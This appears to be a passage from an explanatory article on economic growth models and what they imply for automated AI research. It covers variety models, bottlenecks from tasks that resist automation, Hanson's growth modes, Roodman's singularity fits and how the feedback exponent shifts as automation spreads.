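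In a simplified model, Z is the knowledge of a typical firm, total revenue is proportional to Z^κ, and firms spend a fixed share of that revenue on research. If the number of firms is fixed, Z has a feedback exponent of κ, and growth is steady only if κ is one.

Now suppose the cost of running a firm rises in proportion to Z. Firms enter when revenue exceeds that cost and leave when it falls short. If g is the growth rate of Z, let the number of firms grow at a rate of 5(g − 0.02). Revenue per firm then determines how g changes:

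dg/dt = g[(κ − 1)g − 5(g − 0.02)] = g[0.1 − (6 − κ)g]

With entry, growth settles at 0.1/(6 − κ) for any κ below six. The rate is 1.92% if κ is 0.8, 2% if κ is 1, and 2.08% if κ is 1.2. Without entry, an economy with κ = 1.2 that started at 2% growth would reach a singularity after 250 years.

Massari and Peretto's full model also reduces to a quadratic equation in the growth rate, whose squared term indicates the returns to knowledge. They estimated this equation for a panel of countries since the Industrial Revolution and found evidence of increasing returns. In the simplified version of the model, increasing returns would make growth explode if the number of firms stayed fixed.

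Trammell thinks these models escape the linearity critique. They certainly don't need exactly constant returns in production. But Growiec's theorem still applies, and in the stripped-down version the exact condition is that the cost of running a firm rises in proportion to Z. If that cost rose as Z^1.1, so would revenue per firm, and the feedback exponent would be 1.1 whatever the value of κ. There is some reason to expect the cost to rise with Z, since an entrant has to match the firms it competes with, but less reason to expect it to rise exactly in proportion.

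### The gains from having fewer products

Trammell has a different objection to nearly all the variety models. If growth stays steady only because research spreads over more kinds of products, a society could speed up growth by making fewer kinds.

Suppose each product improves by 2% a year, and that doubling the researchers per product doubles this rate. If a government halves the range of products and moves the researchers to the ones that remain, those products improve by 4% a year. Consumers lose variety, but in the models larger quantities of the remaining products can make up for it. If the elasticity of substitution between products is 4, halving the range costs consumers the equivalent of 21% of their consumption. The faster growth makes up for that within 12 years, after which consumers are better off than they would have been with the full range.

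The government could then halve the range again. Taken literally, almost all the models imply that an economy could produce infinite output arbitrarily quickly by shrinking the range fast enough. That result requires products to be infinitely divisible into smaller ranges and researchers to switch instantly between them, but the gains remain enormous without those assumptions. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that permanently returning to the product variety of early modern times would be about as beneficial as a hundredfold rise in the level of income. Trammell finds it implausible that every country, large firm and charity has overlooked such an opportunity.

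One commenter asked whether different assumptions about what people want could save the models. Trammell sketched a version in which people tire of existing products and value new ones more. It gives steady growth only if its details are just right, which brings back a knife-edge.

Young's 1998 model, the first of the group, avoids the objection because extra researchers on the same product achieve almost nothing. Beyond a fixed minimum effort, progress rises roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of their number, so going from a thousand researchers to a million raises it by only about 36%. *The Extreme Inefficiency* calls such severely diminishing returns empirically questionable. It also objects that the model almost assumes the desired result, since a larger population cannot speed up growth much if extra researchers barely matter.

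### A speed limit on research

Trammell sees two possible lessons for automated research if the variety models are right despite this objection. One is that the economy has been wasting most of its research effort on trivially different products. In that case, automated researchers who coordinated better could produce explosive growth without being smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. The other, which he thinks is much more plausible, is that there is a maximum rate at which anyone can improve a given product. For example, even a brilliant team may be unable to double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes.

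Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write such a limit as

g = f(L)

where f rises with the amount of research labour but never exceeds some ceiling. Automation pushes growth towards the ceiling, and there it stays, however many AI researchers join in. This could supply the upper limit on the gain per cycle that a minimum generation time leaves unexplained.

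The equation assumes that the stock of ideas has no effect on the ceiling. Trammell and Korinek also consider the possibility that better technology raises the ceiling by allowing faster experiments or more effective cooperation between AI systems. Growth can then keep accelerating. If ideas instead get harder to find, the ceiling falls. They think we can only speculate about which will happen once AI does the research.

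Even with a fixed ceiling, the whole economy grows steadily only while people still do essential work in production. If machines can also build more machines without human help, output grows exponentially even if technology doesn't change. When technology improves at a constant rate, the machines multiply faster each year, and output grows doubly exponentially. If technology improves at 2% a year, the growth rate of output would double about every 35 years.

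Competition may also slow research. An innovation earns profits only until a competitor's innovation replaces it, so faster innovation makes each one less rewarding. Trammell and Korinek explain that in models where this limits growth, more research capacity may not help. They cite an example in which AI speeds up one stage of innovation, shortens the monopolies that reward the other stage, and leaves growth slower than before. This limit depends on researchers needing those profits, so a government or company that funded research for other reasons could ignore it.

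### Steady GDP without exponential growth

In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2023) questions whether there is any exponential process to explain. National statisticians calculate each year's growth rate by comparing output with the previous year's at the same prices, then link the yearly rates into an index. This index can rise exponentially even if no single quantity in the economy does.

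In Horii's theory, a constant number of new products appears each year. Each then becomes cheaper or better, which statisticians count as a fall in its quality-adjusted price, and people eventually stop spending much on it. If P is the price of a product relative to the newest one, x is the quantity sold, and both depend only on the product's age τ, measured growth is

g = −∫ x(τ)P′(τ)dτ / ∫ P(τ)x(τ)dτ

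This is the average rate at which relative prices fall, weighted by what people spend on products of each age.

Imagine an economy that always sells 20 products. Each year a new one replaces the oldest, and people spend the same amount on all of them. Over its 20 years on sale, each product's price falls by a third relative to the newest product's. Measured GDP then grows by 2% a year, and after a century it is more than seven times as high. Yet there are still only 20 products, and none ever sells more than 1.5 times its initial quantity.

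Standard variety models cannot do this because they give every product an equal share of spending forever. The 101st product gets less than 1% of spending and the 1,001st less than 0.1%, so new products have to arrive at an exponentially growing rate to matter. In Horii's theory, old products make room for new ones, which can happen because they disappear or because spending on them falls slightly faster than in inverse proportion to their age.

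The theory therefore works at φ = 0, where a fixed research team produces the same number of new products every year. Horii regards this as the most natural value. The theory also works when improvements to each product taper off, as they do for most products other than computers.

The index follows a linear equation, since its yearly change is g times its level. But that linearity comes from the way statisticians build the index, much like the accounting rule Groth described for a stock of oil. The theory still assumes that every generation of products repeats the same life cycle. If prices began to fall by a quarter instead of a third, growth would drop from 2% to about 1.4%. It would then stay there, because the level of the index doesn't affect the next product's life cycle.

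This explanation does not apply to a loop in which more efficient software lets a chip run more AI researchers. The number of researchers a chip can run is a physical quantity that directly affects the next round of research, and it does not depend on how statisticians combine products.

### Tasks that resist automation

Bottlenecks limit growth when an economy needs several kinds of work and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. In 2019 Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones used this idea in a model, later restated by Trammell and Korinek, to explain how growth could stay steady while machines took over more and more work.

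Production consists of many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution ε below one between them. Machines can do some tasks, and only people can do the remaining share, h. Even with unlimited machines, L workers can produce no more than

L/h^(1/(1 − ε))

The table gives this limit as a multiple of what the workers could produce with no machines at all.

| Share of tasks that only people can do | If tasks must be done in fixed proportions (ε = 0) | If ε = 0.5 |
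|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |

Automation raises the limit because it lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks. If machines take over a constant fraction m of those tasks each year, the limit rises at a steady rate of m/(1 − ε). With m = 1% and ε = 0.5, that is 2% a year. Output cannot grow faster than this for long, however fast machines multiply. In a 2026 paper, Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the unautomated tasks "weak links" and argue that they restrain explosive growth.

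Here the exact assumption is that the human share of tasks shrinks at a constant proportional rate, dh/dt = −mh. This would hold if every remaining task had the same chance of being automated each year, whatever had happened to the others. But engineers may automate the easy tasks first, which would make m fall, and better AI may make it rise. If machines instead took over one percentage point of all tasks each year, a human share of 50% would fall to zero in 50 years, which would remove the limit on output.

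New tasks could delay that. Web developers and data scientists do work that did not exist a century ago, and Trammell and Korinek warn that forecasts based on today's list of tasks may predict full automation too early. They add that people have a finite set of abilities. Once machines can match all of those abilities, they can do the new tasks too.

Land and other natural resources could still be a bottleneck after that. If production has the Cobb–Douglas form, land receives a fixed 5% of income and machines can do all the work, output grows at 20 times the rate of technical progress (1/0.05). With technology improving by 1% a year, output would grow at a steady 20%. Before automation, when capital's share was about a third, the same technical progress would have given about 1.5%. The land bottleneck prevents growth from accelerating only while technology improves at a constant rate.

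### The smaller of two returns

The same limit applies to AI research tasks. If the human share of these tasks shrinks at a constant rate m for reasons outside the loop, and AI labour is plentiful, research effort grows at m/(1 − ε). Progress then settles at a steady rate of λm/((1 − ε)β) for a range of parameter values, as it does when hardware grows at its own rate.

AI progress is a main reason that AI can do more of the research, and Tadepalli includes this feedback in the model. When the level of AI technology, A, rises by 1%, AI produces η% more work per unit of hardware on the tasks it can do, which adds to the supply of AI labour. The share of tasks that only people can do also shrinks by μ%, which raises the limit on research effort by μ/(1 − ε)%.

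In the long run, research effort follows whichever of these rises more slowly, so the feedback exponent is

p = 1 − β + λ × (the smaller of η and μ/(1 − ε))

If AI becomes efficient but cannot take over new tasks fast enough, the tasks left to people limit progress. A fixed stock of hardware also limits progress if AI can do nearly everything but becomes no more efficient, because the hardware has to spread its work over more tasks. For example, if the hardware does the work of 1,000 researchers alongside 1,000 people, their total effort can never exceed that of 2,000 researchers.

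Dividing λη and λμ/(1 − ε) by β gives two returns ratios, one for efficiency and one for capability. Growth accelerates only if both are above one, and it is steady only if the smaller is exactly one. So when AI progress drives automation, bottlenecks make acceleration harder, but steady growth is again a knife-edge case. The result also quantifies how fast automation must spread for bottlenecks not to matter, as in the finding by Davidson and colleagues. In Tadepalli's model, bottlenecks stop mattering in the long run once capability returns exceed efficiency returns.

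Tadepalli estimates capability returns from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software rather than more computing power. With ε = 0.61, capability returns are about 3.5. Even if research tasks had to be done in fixed proportions (ε = 0), the same figures would give about 1.35.

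Efficiency returns, at 1.07, are therefore the likelier bottleneck. Tadepalli checked this by drawing the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above one: growth accelerates | 49% |
| Only capability returns above one | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Efficiency returns were the smaller of the two in 80% of draws. That result is more robust than the 49%, because both ratios have the same denominator, the growth of research staff. This growth is hard to measure, but it cannot affect which ratio is smaller.

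The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. Most of Tadepalli's sources give a continuous growth rate of about 0.9 to 1.2 a year, but one estimate, which counts only improvements that work at any scale, is 0.09. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether growth accelerates, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

The method also assumes that METR's software tasks resemble AI research, and that the difficulty of the remaining work follows the same pattern however far automation goes. If the longest tasks are harder to automate than expected from their length, the estimate of capability returns is too high. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be another bottleneck. It may also miss a source of acceleration, because it treats AI that is better than the best human researchers at choosing what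 to study as only a more efficient worker.

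## Growth that passes from one regime to another

The balancing mechanisms in the last section keep growth steady as long as the model's other parameters stay constant. Another reply to the knife-edge argument is that the feedback exponent itself changes. A long period of steady growth could then be a temporary phase, with slower or faster growth before and after it, and there would be no permanent steady growth to explain.

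### An acceleration that ended

Kremer's population series, which starts a million years ago, is one long record of accelerating growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, quotes two of Kremer's regressions, in which the estimated feedback exponents for population are about 2.0 and 2.2.

Kremer adapted a 1988 model by the economist Ronald Lee, in which population and technology support each other on a fixed stock of natural resources. Lee made each growth rate depend on the logarithms of the two levels, so doubling the population adds a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology instead of multiplying it. Growth is then double exponential, with no singularity. Kremer rewrote the model with power laws, which allow a singularity.

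In Kremer's model, income per person can rise well above subsistence only if growth accelerates. Groth notes in *Michael Kremer's population-breeds-ideas model* that with an exponent of exactly one, knowledge, population and output would grow steadily, but income per person would stay near subsistence forever.

Jones extended the account past that point in a 2001 paper, with a simulation that starts in 25,000 BCE and lets parents choose how many children to have. As incomes rise above subsistence, population growth speeds up at first, but later it fades as higher wages lead parents to have fewer children. Roodman reports that Jones set the idea exponent φ at about 0.5 for the whole period. In the first section's example, which used that value and λ = 0.75, p is 1.25 while the number of researchers rises in proportion to technology, and 0.5 once that number stops responding to technology.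 The feedback exponent can therefore fall from above one to below one without any change in how hard ideas are to find.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history as a series of exponentials. Hanson fitted a sum of four exponential terms to 54 estimates, going back to 2 million BC, of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. The slowest-growing term starts out largest, and faster ones overtake it in turn.

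| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term in | Doublings of world product it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 |
| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | more than 6.3 |

The third term seems to be there only because a simple sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. Hanson preferred a version with three modes that can replace or assist one another. In that version, farming mostly replaced hunting, since both needed the same land and labour, while industry grew gradually alongside farming. The doubling times are 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry.

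The growth rate of a sum of exponentials can rise even though each term grows at a constant rate. If an old sector grows at 1% a year and a new one, which starts as 1% of the economy, grows at 10%, the economy's growth rate rises from about 1.1% toward 10% as the new sector's share increases.

| Year | New sector's share | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 6% | 1.5% |
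| 40 | 27% | 3.4% |
| 60 | 69% | 7.2% |
| 80 | 93% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 99% | 9.9% |

Each sector has a feedback exponent of exactly one throughout. The whole economy's growth rate rises for decades because the mix of sectors is changing, and then settles at the new sector's rate.

The simplest explanation Hanson considers for why faster growth did not start earlier is that each mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. Chance may also play a part, if people in a larger economy make more attempts to find a new mode. Hanson suggests looking for the new mode inside the old economy, and offers scientific journals as a candidate. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took about a century to double.

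Growiec's *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth* gives a more structural account, in which each new era (agricultural, industrial and now digital) opens a previously inactive dimension of development and changes which inputs matter most. In the digital era these are hardware and software. Growth accelerates from one era to the next. By Growiec's own theorem, adding a dimension makes steady growth harder to explain, because the new dimension is a variable with its own growth equation and so adds a row and a column to the matrix whose determinant must be zero. Exponents that balanced in the old era will generally not balance in the new one.

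### Steps or a single curve?

Hanson's four-term sum has an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting curve with a singularity. But the sum has eight adjustable numbers and the curve has three, so we should expect the sum to fit better.

The two descriptions also nearly agree over long enough periods. In Hanson's three-mode version, world product doubled 8.9 times under hunting, and the growth rate then rose by the equivalent of 7.9 doublings. A power law that raised the growth rate by that much over that range would have an exponent of 1 + 7.9/8.9, or 1.89. The same calculation for farming and industry gives 1.95. Both are close to Kremer's estimates. The two descriptions therefore disagree about what happened between the jumps, where the data are poorest.

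Roodman fitted one accelerating curve to world product since 10,000 BCE, allowing for random shocks that affect all later growth. The estimated feedback exponent is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date for the singularity is 2047. Most observations fall near the middle of the range the model predicts from the previous one. But world product was increasingly high relative to the model's predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has fallen increasingly far behind them since 1960. A jump in growth during the Industrial Revolution, followed by a levelling off, would produce this pattern.

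*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) found most premodern data extremely unreliable. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well as a long acceleration. Roodman had mostly compared acceleration with a constant growth rate throughout history, a much weaker alternative.

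The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a series of three exponentials fits terribly after 1500, the period with the best data. He agreed that the estimates for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. Dropping them removes some of the evidence for continuous acceleration, but also one of the main pieces of evidence against it.

Hanson's models have a mixed record as forecasts. When Hanson fitted the four-term version only to data up to 1900, it predicted that world product would rise 35-fold over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The three-mode version, which Hanson preferred, predicted only a 22-fold rise. Fitted to all the data, the three-mode version implies that world product would double in about 13 years after 2000, but by Roodman's figures the doubling took 19 years.

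An abrupt take-off can also happen without any change in the exponents. Roodman used the same fixed equations to simulate two runs of an economy in which technology, capital, population and skills all feed one another and wear out at constant rates. In one run, the economy stays nearly still for a very long time and then explodes around the year 1800. In the other, every input except population starts just 0.3% lower, wear and tear outweighs the feedback, and the economy never takes off.

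### How automation moves the exponent

In AI research there is a specific reason for the exponent to change. Suppose machines do a share s of the research tasks and a fixed number of people, H, do the rest. If the tasks combine in the Cobb–Douglas form, research effort is proportional to H^(1 − s)(CA)^s for any given s. Putting this into the idea production function gives

p = 1 + λs − β

The exponent is 1 − β with no automation, as for a fixed human team, and 1 + λ − β with full automation. If λ is 1 and β is 0.7, the exponent rises from 0.3 to 1.3 as automation spreads, and passes one when machines do 70% of the tasks.

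Growth would become steady only if automation stopped at that share, and there is no obvious reason why it should. If it stopped at 60%, the exponent would stay at 0.9 and growth would slow, while at 80% the exponent would stay at 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

While automation is still spreading, even an exponent of exactly one doesn't hold growth steady. The growth rate, g, then changes for two reasons, and its own percentage rate of change is

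λ × ds/dt × ln k + (p − 1)g

where k is the amount of labour on each automated task divided by the amount on each task that people still do. The second term is the feedback loop, which vanishes at p = 1. The first is the direct gain from handing another task to more plentiful machine labour, and it continues for as long as automation does.

Suppose that at first efficiency grows 30% a year and the hardware can do as much work as the entire human staff, and that machines take over another tenth of the tasks every year.

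| Year | Tasks automated | p | Growth rate of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.5 | 35% |
| 4 | 40% | 0.7 | 39% |
| 6 | 60% | 0.9 | 47% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 55% |
| 8 | 80% | 1.1 | 69% |
| 10 | 100% | 1.3 | 152% |

The exponent is below one for the first seven years, yet growth speeds up throughout. Without automation, the growth rate would have fallen to about 10% by year 10. In year 7, when the exponent is exactly one, each automated task has nearly seven times as much labour as each human one. The growth rate is then rising by about 19% of its value a year. By year 10, the loop is a little over two years from a singularity if returns stay the same.

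The even pace of automation is a made-up assumption, and the choice of a Cobb–Douglas form affects the result. If tasks substitute for one another less easily, the tasks left to people hold research back for longer, as in Tadepalli's model.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord sketches a path with four phases. At first, AI improves exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards a minimum set by machine speed, and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches that minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, progress approaches a ceiling and levels off. The whole curve is S-shaped, with an unusually steep middle.

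The feedback exponent along this path starts at one, rises above it, returns to one and then drops below it. Growth is exponential in both phases where the exponent is one, but for different reasons. If ideas get harder to find, growth at a human pace is steady only while the supply of researchers or hardware keeps rising. At machine speed, growth is steady only if every cycle brings the same percentage gain, as the earlier example of a shortest possible cycle showed.

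Progress may continue after the last phase. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from the limits of a particular technology, such as silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. The best possible silicon chip might still perform far below what physics allows. If AI levelled off because it had reached the limits of one technology, a different sort of chip or algorithm could start the sequence again.

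### What keeps growth steady within a regime

Hanson's modes grow exponentially because Hanson built the model from exponential terms, the usual way to describe growth within a particular period. Switching between modes explains why industry grew faster than farming, but not why the growth rate should have been constant during either. Each regime still needs its own balancing mechanism, such as the steadily growing workforce in Jones's model. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes, but knows of no simple set of differential equations that would produce them.

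With switching, that mechanism has to work only for a while, so rough balance is enough, and that is much easier to explain than exact balance. By the earlier rule, the growth rate stays within a factor of two of its starting value if the exponent is within ln 2/ln R of one, where R is the total gain. If the gain is n doublings, that distance is 1/n. Farming added 7.5 doublings to world product, so any exponent from about 0.87 to 1.13 would have given roughly steady growth throughout.

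Growth may also have been less steady than Hanson's model assumes. Garfinkel thinks that if growth was not one long acceleration, it was most likely irregular within each earlier era but stayed below some rough maximum. That would explain why growth was low without assuming a constant rate.

Even modern growth may not be exponential. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity has risen in a straight line across countries and periods, by about the same amount each year. Further back, the record looks like several straight lines joined together, each with its own slope. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same result with a statistical method that begins by giving the straight line a low probability. (This is Callum Jones, not the Jones of the linearity critique.)

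Growth along a straight line has a feedback exponent of zero, so its percentage rate halves whenever the level doubles. A series of such lines can still look exponential. Suppose productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year. After 50 years it has reached 200 and its growth rate has fallen from 2% to 1%. If the yearly gain then jumps to 4 points, the growth rate returns to 2%. If the gain keeps doubling every time the level does, growth averages about 1.4% a year, and the changes of regime would produce long-run exponential growth. But the jumps would have to raise the yearly gain in exact proportion to the level, which is the same condition that the linear equation imposes on growth within a single regime.

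### Speeding up and slowing down in turn

If the exponent changes, AI progress can speed up and slow down in turn. The sign of p − 1 still shows which way the loop is pushing growth at a given moment, but not how long that will last. In another of Roodman's simulations, production uses up natural resources. Output accelerates toward an explosion as before, but it exhausts the resources and falls to zero.

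A sequence of steady regimes can still end in a singularity. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes Hanson's paper as the main attempt to explore whether another, faster mode could follow the present one. Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will resemble earlier ones and gets a world economy that doubles every one to three weeks. Roodman points out that the same reasoning then applies to the mode after that. Suppose the current mode doubles output every 15 years, every mode lasts for eight doublings, and each is 150 times faster than the one before. The current mode then lasts 120 years, and the infinitely many later modes together last about ten months. Output therefore becomes infinite in finite time, even though growth is exactly exponential within every mode.

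### Just before a switch

A forecaster watching only total output would get little warning. In the two-sector example, growth rises from 1.1% to 1.5% over the first 20 years, which could easily pass for noise. In Hanson's illustration of a mode that doubles output every 2.3 weeks, the growth rate is less than 0.4% above its usual level in 2040 and 6% above it in 2041, so a usual rate of 4% would have risen to about 4.2%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

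The forecaster could instead watch small, fast-growing sectors, since the new sector in the example grows at 10% from the start. But Hanson observes that such sectors almost always slow down as the size of the surrounding economy limits their growth, so most warnings based on them would be false.

People who extrapolate an acceleration can be just as wrong when it ends. Slate Star Codex's *1960* imagines economists in ancient Egypt and Rome plotting how long the economy took to double, and all finding that the economy would become infinite around the early 21st century. The forecast would have seemed reliable for thousands of years, until the acceleration stopped. (Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient data apply here too.) When fitted to data up to 1700, Roodman's model gives only about a one in ten chance of world product being as high in 1820 as it actually was, so the Industrial Revolution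 would have surprised even a forecaster who expected growth to speed up.

A forecaster who fits a curve to past progress in AI research could also mistake the effect of automating more tasks for feedback. Over the first four years of the automation example, efficiency rises about fourfold and its growth rate increases from 30% to 39%. A power law fitted to those figures would have an exponent of about 1.18, which would lead the forecaster to predict a singularity. But the true exponent in year 4 is 0.7, so growth would slow if automation stopped there.

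It would be safer to estimate λ and β separately and to track the automated share s directly, provided λ and β stay the same as machines take over. The exponent reaches one when s reaches β/λ. If λ is 1 and the forecaster knows only that β is between 0.5 and 1, that could happen when machines do anywhere from half to all of the research.
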